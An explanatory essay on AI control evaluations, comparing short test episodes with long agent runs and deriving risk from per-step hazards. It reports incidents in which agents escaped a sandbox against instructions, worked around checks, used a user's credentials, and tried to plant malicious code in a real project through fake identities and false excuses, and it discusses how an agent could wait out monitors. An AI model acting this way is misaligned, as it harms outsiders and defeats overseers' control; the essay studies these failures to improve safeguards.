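# Short control evaluations and long-running AI agents

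## Control evaluations, episodes and the length of real agent runs

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards prevent harm from an AI agent that the testers assume is trying to cause it. An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools, so it can run programs, edit files and send messages as well as write text. Companies use agents for programming, research and office work, but nobody can yet establish with confidence what a given model would try to do in every situation. A control evaluation does not require knowing this, because the testers assume the worst about the agent's intentions and measure how often it would get a harmful act past a given combination of monitoring, access rights and human review.

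Control evaluations usually consist of short, bounded tasks, while agents in real use can run for hours or days. Whether results from the short tasks are evidence about long runs depends on what the evaluation measures and on what "long" means.

### What the test measures

The testers choose a task of the sort the agent does in deployment, such as fixing a bug in a company's software, and specify a harmful outcome that would count as a failure, such as a leak of customer records. They then put safeguards around the agent. These typically include a monitor (a person or model that reads the agent's actions and can flag, pause or stop them), limits on what the agent can access, and a set amount of human reviewing time. A red team of people or models tries to make the safeguards fail. It simulates an agent with bad intentions, often by instructing a model to pursue the harmful outcome while doing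 the ordinary task.

An episode is one test task of this kind, with a fixed start, a limit on length and a score at the end. The agent works in a fresh copy of the environment until it finishes or reaches the limit, and the testers record its trajectory, which is the sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations. They then score whether the harm occurred and whether the safeguards caught it in time. They also need episodes with an honest agent to measure how many false alarms a given monitor setting produces, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every attack but be useless.

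The testers use the results to produce a safety estimate, which is the probability of undetected or unprevented harm. If harm gets through in 6 of 300 hostile episodes, the estimate is 2 percent. If it gets through in none, the estimate is still not zero. A true rate of 1 percent would produce 300 clean episodes about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05), so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent.

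That figure is a rate per episode, measured with a particular red team, on particular tasks, within a particular limit on length. Applying it to deployment assumes that the red team was at least as good at causing harm as the deployed agent would be, and that the episodes were similar enough to the real work. They can differ from it in many ways, including length.

### How an agent works through an assignment

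Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web shop prints the wrong date on some invoices, and to fix it. The model can only read and write text, so a surrounding program, known as a scaffold or harness, carries out its commands. The program first sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command, perhaps to search the code for every place that handles dates. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The model's next commands open a file, change a line and run the shop's tests. Two tests fail, so the model changes another line. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, cites the programmer Simon Willison's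 definition of an agent: a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

A tool call is one use of a tool, and a step is one pass through the loop. A run is everything the agent does on the assignment, from when it starts until it stops or someone stops it.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context is the text it can draw on at a given moment, including its instructions and its earlier work. In a basic loop, the model retains nothing between steps, so the program sends the earlier text again each time and the context grows with each step. If the instructions and the request take up 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500, the context holds 65,000 tokens after 40 steps. A model that can take in at most 200,000 tokens would reach that limit after 130 steps.

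Compaction gets around this limit. Before the context is full, the software replaces the long record with a summary, which the model often writes. For the invoices, the summary might record that the fault lies in the conversion between timezones, which files the agent has changed and which tests still fail. The agent then continues from a few thousand tokens instead of nearly 200,000. This can happen repeatedly, so the size of the context doesn't limit the length of a run. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless it can look it up in a file. The stored trajectory can still be complete, so a monitor may be able to read parts of the agent's history that the agent cannot.

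With compaction, a run ends when the work is finished, a person intervenes, or the agent uses up its token budget. This budget is the amount of text the agent may read and write before the software stops it.

### Three measures of length

The invoice repair might take a freelance programmer three hours, but take the agent twenty minutes and 40 steps. Published figures about "long" tasks variously use human working time, agent running time and number of steps.

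Human working time measures the size of a task. The best-known measure based on it is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six attempts at each task, under a limit on time and tokens, and fits a curve to the results. The fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly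 because they take fewer actions.

Clock time is how long the agent runs. It depends on hardware speed, how many agents share the work and time spent waiting. If the web shop's tests take an hour, each round of testing adds an hour to the agent's run without making it harder or adding decisions.

Steps and tokens measure the activity itself, but a run's token count depends on what is included. In the invoice example, the finished record is 65,000 tokens long. The model also rereads the whole context at every step, which adds up to about 1.4 million tokens over 40 steps. Both figures are correct, though they differ about twentyfold. A third count, output tokens, covers only the text the model writes and is much smaller.

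The time a task takes people can differ greatly from the time it takes an agent. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, but for decades nobody managed to formalise it, that is, to write the proof in a language in which a computer can check every step. A community effort to do so in the proof language Lean began in 2024, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported on a mathematician with a five-year grant for the work. A grant period is not a count of hours, but it puts the human working time in years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude finished the formalisation in 11 days. Anthropic's technical report adds that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics.

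Two months later the company proved the theorem again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) compares the two runs. The first used dozens of agents and roughly 6 billion output tokens. The second used 1,000 agents and about 2 billion output tokens, an average of about 2 million per agent. It took 28.7 hours, a ninth of the time the first run took, although the theorem had become no easier for a human. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the second team ran a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

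These measures of length matter for safety in different ways. An agent that takes more steps has more opportunities to do harm and produces more material for a monitor to read. Whether a person can intervene before damage is done depends on elapsed time, and a thousand agents working in parallel leave less time to intervene. The time a human would need to do the same work roughly indicates how much the agent can accomplish, and probably how hard its work is to review.

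### How long agents work in deployment

The length of tasks that models can complete is growing fast. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour. They found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

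Most of the work people ask agents to do is brief. Anthropic's autonomy study reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn's length is the clock time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat.

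Anthropic thinks that practice lags behind what the models can do, but cautions that those 45 minutes are not directly comparable with a horizon of many hours, because the 45 minutes are elapsed time and the horizon measures task difficulty. The figures also understate how long whole runs last, since an agent that stops to ask which of two fixes the developer prefers ends its turn before finishing its assignment. They do show how long the agent goes without human input, which matters at least as much for control. The figures cover interactive sessions with one company's product, up to early 2026.

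No equally systematic source describes the multi-day runs that have appeared since. The Fermat projects are individual cases. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another, an internal OpenAI model whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. These cases show that such runs happen, but no published count shows how common they are.

### How long the tests are

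Safety tests have mostly used short agent runs. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares sets of recorded agent trajectories that researchers use to assess safety. The six existing sets average between 1.49 and 6.92 tool calls per trajectory. The comparison also includes the laboratory's own longer test of how well monitors recognise unsafe behaviour.

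| Test set | Trajectories | Average tool calls | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSE-Safety | 1,476 | 1.49 | 470 |
| ASSE-Security | 817 | 1.62 | 780 |
| R-Judge | 564 | 1.79 | 470 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 2.97 | 3,950 |
| ATBench500 | 500 | 3.49 | 1,520 |
| HINTBench | 596 | 6.92 | 4,780 |
| ATBench-Pro | 1,000 | 48.98 | 57,510 |

In the invoice example, the agent would reach its first failed test after about seven tool calls. The average agent in the second Fermat run wrote about 400 times as much text as the average HINTBench trajectory contains in total.

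These sets contain finished records for a model or a person to judge. They are not full control evaluations, because no red team works against live safeguards. A control evaluation with a live agent can run considerably longer. The table is therefore better evidence about the field's habits than about any particular safety estimate.

Capability tests have moved further toward long tasks. *AgencyBench* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 138 tasks across 32 scenarios drawn from everyday uses of AI. A scenario takes an average of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of execution. But long tasks are still scarce in capability testing. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or longer, but only to 31 out of 228. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. Long tasks are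 expensive to design, and getting a human time for comparison means paying a professional to spend days on each one.

### The question that the difference raises

Suppose testers have a safety estimate from episodes of at most *L* steps, and a company wants to run the same agent with the same safeguards for fifty or a thousand times *L* steps. Which conclusions from the episodes still hold?

Some conclusions from control evaluations should hold for runs of any length. If an agent's environment has no connection to the outside world, and nothing the agent can do will create one, then the agent is as confined at step 10,000 as at step 10. But a failure rate measured in short episodes may not carry over to long runs, because the episodes never sampled the conditions that develop later. By step 10,000 the agent may be working from a summary of a summary, among files it wrote days earlier, with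 stored experience of its surroundings that no agent in a test had time to acquire. These conditions are not necessarily more dangerous, since a longer record also gives a monitor more evidence and more chances to step in, but the rate from short episodes can't establish whether the risk is higher or lower.

Long runs do not all pose the problem equally. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split up and done separately. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts. Similarly, an agent that answers support requests for a week, with a fresh context and unchanged files for each, is doing something close to a series of episodes. Rebuilding the support system over the same week is different, because what the agent does on Friday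 depends on what it did on Monday.

The short test sets are about the right length for most present use, because a 45-second turn leaves room for only a few tool calls. They are shorter than the longest runs, which are few but may be the ones that people watch least closely. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share among new users, though they also interrupted it more often.

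## What long runs revealed that earlier tests had missed

In the summer of 2026, two organisations reported that AI agents had behaved during long runs in ways they had not expected from earlier testing. OpenAI described an internal model that its staff had been using. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described agents whose hacking skills it had been measuring. Neither case was a control evaluation, because nobody had assigned the agents a harmful goal. Both cases prompted investigations into what had gone wrong, and the length of the runs was one of several suspected causes.

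### An OpenAI model built for long work

OpenAI designed a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods. In the spring, it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model and reported on 20 July that this use had revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

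One failure came during work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a training method that improved the result significantly. It was told to post the result only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but it instead followed the contest's rules for submitting on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

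In a different task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and tried to recover them. An automated check blocked the first attempt. The model then worked around the check and said so openly in its reasoning and in comments to its user.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations, which are tests designed to provoke the same kinds of behaviour. It reasoned that an evaluation should match real use in both the kinds of work and the length of the runs. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and made it easier for users to inspect what a long session had done. OpenAI reports that when the model improved on the new evaluations, it also behaved more safely in later use. This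 is encouraging, but the company gives no figures, and tests built from known failures are best at catching those same failures.

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one, the model started a second agent with looser permissions than the job required. In another, it logged into other machines under its user's name and tried and failed to reach machines belonging to colleagues. In a third, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out, so the low severity of that case was partly luck.

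Such a replay does not repeat the original run exactly. The model's choices are partly random and the rebuilt environment is imperfect, so the model may not attempt the same misaligned action again. If it misbehaves in six of ten replays, only those six test whether the safeguards catch the behaviour. OpenAI does not say how many replays it ran or in how many the model misbehaved.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access to the model. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time.

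### Whether length caused OpenAI's failures

OpenAI attributes the failures largely to persistence, a model's tendency to keep trying when something blocks it. Persistence makes runs longer, but it is a property of the model and does not come from a longer time limit. Extra time would have changed little for the earlier models in the speedrun, because they stopped on their own. The new model needed its full hour, and testers who stopped it after twenty minutes would have recorded that the sandbox held. A test could still have caught this failure without matching the longest deployed runs, because an hour is far shorter than the days or weeks over which such models may work.

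The new model may also have been better at finding weaknesses, and a simple comparison with earlier models cannot separate skill from persistence. Testers could separate them by giving an earlier model the same task and telling it to carry on each time it stopped, until it had also spent an hour on the barrier. If it then got out, it had lacked persistence; otherwise, skill is the better explanation. The clash between the two sets of instructions is another possible cause, which testers could check by deleting the contest's request for a GitHub submission. OpenAI did find that the length of a run itself made its models worse at remembering instructions.

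Such failures also surface late because a review cannot include runs that last longer than the review itself. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before it gave more of its staff agents based on Mythos Preview, one of its earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use, and that Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty of testing long runs on a network in a short period.

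### The UK institute's cyber tests

AISI's incident began five days after OpenAI published its account. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge over many steps, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made a total of 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Reviewers counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July.

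| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. Nine of the 43 runs (21 percent) went wrong, but some may have done so because an earlier one did, so isolated runs could give a quite different rate.

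AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so by then the earliest unsanctioned behaviour was up to three days old. The software project's human maintainer had refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

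AISI had seen nothing so clear before, and it has been searching its records for any similar behaviour that went unnoticed in earlier tests. The search has so far covered about 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That is an average of only about 100 messages per transcript, though the longest may have had many more.

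### How the most serious run developed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published on 23 October 2026, examines one of the nine Mythos 5 runs in detail and the other eight more briefly. In the main run, the agent had to retrieve protected data from a small simulated network. Its instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*.

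After permitted methods failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and it searched the site for a project from which that machine might download software. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code to them, and sent emails posing as a human user. An outside developer examined other code from the same agent and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent responded by inventing a second person to vouch for the change.

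When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an honest mistake, pretended to correct them and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainers never accepted the code, and the agent kept pressing them until it used up its token budget and the run ended.

Anthropic then replayed the run many times from different points, without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points. That fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the agent's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. In replays that started midway through the attack or late in it, the agent stopped on its own 2 percent of the time. Editing the transcript to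 show that it was dealing with real developers raised this to only 5 percent.

The early figures count attacks that began and the late ones count attacks that stopped, so this comparison uses the share of replays in which the agent held back. Without the edits, it held back in 17 percent of early replays and 2 percent of late ones. With the edits, it held back in 87 percent of early replays and 5 percent of late ones. A mention of real people therefore made a large difference before the attack and very little once it was under way. Anthropic hypothesizes that the agent had built up a kind of "momentum". The evidence is limited because the early and late edits were different, a Claude model simulated the results of the agent's actions in longer replays, and Anthropic relied on language models to classify what happened.

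Momentum would be related to run length but distinct from it. Late in the run, the agent has taken more steps, but it has also already lied to people and submitted malicious code. Anthropic could vary the two separately by giving the model a long history of harmless failed attempts in some replays and a short history in which the attack has already begun in others. If the agent presses on mainly in the short replays, its own earlier conduct matters more than the number of steps.

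The 83 percent figure means that the attack was already the usual outcome at those early points, so testers could replay from there without repeating everything that came before. An ordinary short episode, however, starts from a clean environment and would probably end before the agent had run out of permitted things to try.

### Explanations other than length

AISI names several causes, and some are at least as plausible as the length of the runs. One is that the task was hard and the faulty instructions sometimes made it harder. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions, the agent tried to attack the forbidden route. (These are not the same 10 runs as those with actions against outsiders.) But the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed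 to solve the task as intended.

The effects of run length are hard to separate from those of difficulty, because difficulty makes runs longer. An agent that solves the challenge in fifty steps stops there, while one that can't solve it may continue until it uses up its token budget. The longest runs will therefore tend to be those in which the agent was most stuck. If these runs also contain the most misconduct, either their length or the difficulty could explain it.

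Open internet access and disabled filters explain how the damage could have reached outsiders, but not why 10 runs went wrong and 112 did not, because both were part of the general set-up. Without a connection, the agent could not have contacted the maintainers. The developers' filters might have blocked the attack, and Anthropic wrote in its assessment that the safeguards on Fable 5, a closely related model on general release, would have flagged it immediately. But these conditions mostly affect what an agent can do and have less effect on whether it will try.

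According to Out-Law's report on AISI's technical account, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had been unsure whether models with alignment training, which is meant to make them respect such limits, needed to be told. One more sentence in the instructions might have prevented the incident, but OpenAI's case casts doubt on this because its model was explicitly told where to post its result and posted it elsewhere anyway.

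The choice of model clearly made a difference. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, compared with 1 of 79 for the other six models together. The gap is large, though part of it could come from how the faulty instructions and the two cyber ranges were distributed among the models. Greater capability may be one reason, because a more capable agent can see and carry out plans that a weaker one cannot.

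Newer Claude models attacked less often in tests, but a newer OpenAI model attacked more often. The Claude models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of Anthropic's replays, according to Bot Mutiny, although they were continuing from Mythos 5's earlier work and not their own. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, caution that newer Claude models also suspect more often that they are being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the newer OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often in simulated tests than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had.

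To measure the effect of run length, testers would need to keep the model, tools and safeguards the same and vary length separately from task difficulty. Half the tasks could be long but solvable through steady progress, and half could have no permitted solution. Testers would run each kind with a small token budget and a large one, using a simulated internet. If length itself raises the risk, misconduct should become more frequent per step late in the solvable runs too. If being stuck is the cause, the solvable runs should show no misconduct however long they last, and misconduct in the others should begin soon after the last permitted method fails.

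The same design can test the other explanations. In half the runs, testers could add a sentence forbidding action against outsiders. They could also repeat the whole experiment with an older model. Switching the filters back on would show how many attempts they stop. AISI could start with the 122 runs it already has, by noting when the first unsanctioned action occurred in each of the 10 runs that had one, and how many of the other runs were still going then.

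### What these cases can show about a control evaluation

The failure rates above are not safety estimates, because these agents did harmful things while trying to finish their tasks, whereas a red team would try to cause harm without being noticed. OpenAI's model announced what it was doing, and AISI's agent set off an alarm with unusual network traffic. An agent that was deliberately hiding would avoid both if it could, so the safeguards that caught these agents might do worse in a control evaluation.

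OpenAI's replay comes closest to a control evaluation, because it tested safeguards on a model with a record of misbehaviour and looked at what they missed. But it lacked an adversary, and it drew on environments in which OpenAI already knew something had gone wrong. The set would therefore have left out any misconduct that escaped notice the first time, which is the kind a control evaluation most needs to measure.

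The AISI run shows that a control evaluation's result can depend on when the episode ends. If an evaluation stopped when a reviewer first rejected the malicious code, the testers would record a success for the safeguard. In the actual run, the agent came back with excuses, altered code and an invented supporter, and the maintainers had to keep refusing. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A test of human review therefore needs to include repeated attempts, and preferably reviewers who have other work to do.

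Resetting the environment between episodes can also hide whether one agent's misconduct makes the next agent's easier. Giving each of AISI's agents a fresh copy of the environment, with no shared internet, would have been safer, but then none of them could have found the accounts and materials that another had left on GitHub.

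## From a failure rate per episode to the risk of a long run

A control evaluation produces a failure rate per episode, but a company that leaves an agent running for days needs to know the risk over the whole run. The hazard links the two. It is the probability of a failure at a given step if none has occurred before it. A failure here means harm that the safeguards neither detect in time nor prevent.

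Write *h*₁ for the hazard at step 1, *h*₂ for the hazard at step 2, and so on. A run gets through step 1 without a failure with probability 1 − *h*₁. If it does, it gets through step 2 with probability 1 − *h*₂, so it gets through both with probability (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂). Continuing in this way up to step *T*, and subtracting the result from one, gives the risk of at least one failure:

risk over *T* steps = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) ⋯ (1 − *h*ₜ) ⋯ = 1 − ∏(1 − *h*ₜ)

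The formula is exact for any run, because each hazard is conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier. Testers need assumptions only to supply hazards for steps they never tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses an expression of the same form for the risk that at least one of many queries to a deployed model produces a harmful answer.

### What 300 clean episodes allow

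The same calculation works with whole episodes in place of steps. At 95 percent confidence, the zero-failure bound for *N* clean episodes is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or roughly 3/*N*, which gives a limit of about 1 percent for 300 episodes. If the hazard is constant and the episodes are independent, a run as long as 100 episodes could have a failure risk of up to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

This is the highest risk the tests don't rule out, and the actual risk may be far lower. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent per episode, 300 test episodes would all be clean about three times in four, and the long run would carry a risk of about 10 percent.

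Testers would need about 29,800 clean episodes, or about 298 clean full-length runs, to bring the upper bound on the run's risk down to 1 percent. Both options take the same amount of testing, because only the total length tested matters when the hazard is constant. But the bound from full-length runs, unlike the one from short episodes, would hold even if the hazard weren't constant.

A simpler calculation multiplies the failure rate by the amount of use, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for queries to a model. At 1 percent per episode, 100 episodes produce one failure on average. The paper presents this as a first approximation that leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour. Correlation changes the chance of having any failure, but not the average. An average of one failure per run could mean one failure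 in every run, or 100 failures in one run out of 100.

### When the hazard falls or rises

Most of the evidence on how hazards change over time concerns agents failing at their tasks, not harm getting past safeguards. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's hazard is constant per minute of human working time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a larger gap, with 80 percent horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as 50 percent horizons.

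Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter, *k*, is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI agents were mostly around 0.6.

The curve's shape, *k*, greatly affects the risk over a long run. If the risk over the first episode length is 1 percent, a Weibull curve puts the risk over *n* episode lengths at 1 − 0.99^(*n*^*k*). For a run of 100 episode lengths, that is 15 percent when *k* is 0.6, 63 percent when it is 1 and 92 percent when it is 1.2. Testers can't use a set of clean episodes to choose between these values, because it contains no failures whose timing they could compare.

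The average hazard can fall even if no individual run becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose one run in ten has a hazard of 10 percent per episode and the others have none. The average hazard in the first episode is 1 percent. Among runs that have not failed after 20 episodes, it is about 0.13 percent, because most of the risky runs have already failed. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that a mixture of this kind can produce the falling curves in the METR data. Even a hazard that rises within every task can produce them if tasks differ enough in difficulty.

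Running the same task repeatedly gives more information, because repeated runs of one task tend to agree when tasks differ greatly from each other. Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's data, and found no evidence that hazards fall over the course of a task and some evidence that they rise for several of the strongest models. The analysis assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length.

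That assumption failed when Zhao tested it on chains of simple arithmetic. The model Qwen3-8B worked through 100 chains, eight times each, in a version with 24 steps and a version with 48. The first 24 steps were identical. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. This appears to be mainly because the model had to look things up in longer lists of numbers in the long version. A second model, tested at 48 and 96 steps, showed a larger drop, about half of it due to the longer lists.

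Testers make the same assumption when they treat an episode as a sample of the first part of a deployed run. But a company may give its agent a far larger assignment than any in the tests, which could change how the agent behaves from the start. Zhao's chains show that the assumption can fail, but they involved no tools or safeguards, so they don't show how badly it fails for agents.

Errors can also make failure more likely at later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long series of simple operations and found that they became less accurate when their history contained more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes this research, reports that models that reason before answering did not. Whether small lapses make a safety failure more likely in the same way is a separate question,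 though the replays of the AISI incident suggest that misconduct tends to continue once it begins.

Testers can measure the hazard at each step if they record when the first failure happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, an agent making a claim that ends its episode. The method estimates a separate baseline for each step. Agents that reach the 20-step limit without making a claim count as evidence about those 20 steps only. Similarly, a control evaluation episode without a failure is evidence only about the steps it covered.

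### When failures cluster

Suppose one run in a hundred fails in every episode and the other 99 never fail. The failure rate per episode is still 1 percent, but the risk that a given run contains a failure is also 1 percent, instead of the 63 percent it would be over 100 episodes with independent failures. For a known failure rate per episode, clustering therefore lowers the risk that any single run contains a failure.

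When failures depend on the task, the failure rate is also harder to estimate. If the 300 test episodes consist of 30 tasks run ten times each, and the task alone determines whether the safeguards fail, the testers have only 30 independent observations. The upper bound on the failure rate after zero failures then rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent. In the METR data, outcomes do depend heavily on the task. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all runs of a task by the same model had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, against about 60 percent if runs had been independent. Those outcomes measure success at ordinary work, but a monitor with a blind spot for one kind of file could plausibly produce the same pattern in a control evaluation. If none of the 30 tasks contained such a file, repeating them would never reveal the blind spot.

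### What a failed attempt costs the agent

The 63 percent figure also depends on what happens when an attack fails. Suppose a red team attacks in every episode and succeeds in 1 percent of them, while the safeguards catch the other attacks and shut the agent down. A deployed agent that attacks at its first chance will then succeed 1 percent of the time, no matter how long its run could have lasted.

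An agent that can recognise the 1 percent of situations in which an attack would work could do much better by behaving well until one arises, leaving no failed attempts for a monitor to notice. Over 100 episodes, the chance that at least one such situation arises is about 63 percent. A real agent would misjudge some situations, so its chance of success would probably be between 1 and 63 percent. A red team in a short episode may also be free to wait, but it has to find its opportunity before the episode ends.

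Jones and colleagues studied how the best opportunity improves with scale, using queries instead of agent runs. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a small test set, then extrapolated from the highest probabilities to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when short episodes are used to forecast long runs, because short episodes never include the situations that arise late in a long run.

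Failed attempts can also leave the agent better placed for the next one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four stages, where testers try an agent ten times on each stage and it fails every time. They calculate how many further attempts the agent could make, counting each try at a single stage, before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results cover at least 169 attempts. If it keeps the stages it has already passed, they cover only 10. (The confidence level is 97.5 percent in both cases.)

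The AISI agents that reused accounts left by an earlier agent had kept progress in this sense. The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of success at each stage never rises above what the tests measured, whatever has happened before, which would not hold for an agent that learns from its failures.

### A direct comparison of 4 and 10 turns

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, ran the same scenarios with two different limits on length, so their results can be used to check the constant-hazard prediction. In each scenario, a simulated user presses an agent to overstep its authority, for example by closing a building permit while a fire inspection is outstanding. Another model judges whether the agent behaved unsafely. This is not a control evaluation, because the pressure comes from the user and nobody assumes that the agent wants to cause harm.

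The main tests allowed up to 4 turns. The researchers compared limits of 4 and 10 turns by running 180 scenarios, spread over five models, under each limit. The overall share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3 percent with the 4-turn limit to 49.4 percent with the 10-turn limit.

If the hazard is constant, the chance of staying safe for 10 turns is the chance of staying safe for 4 turns raised to the power of 2.5. For long-horizon instability, the category in which small errors build up over many steps, 37.1 percent of episodes stayed safe with the 4-turn limit. We would therefore expect about 8 percent to stay safe with the 10-turn limit and 92 percent to be unsafe.

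| Risk category | Scenarios | Unsafe, 4-turn limit | Unsafe, 10-turn limit | Prediction from constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92% |
| 14 other categories | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60% |

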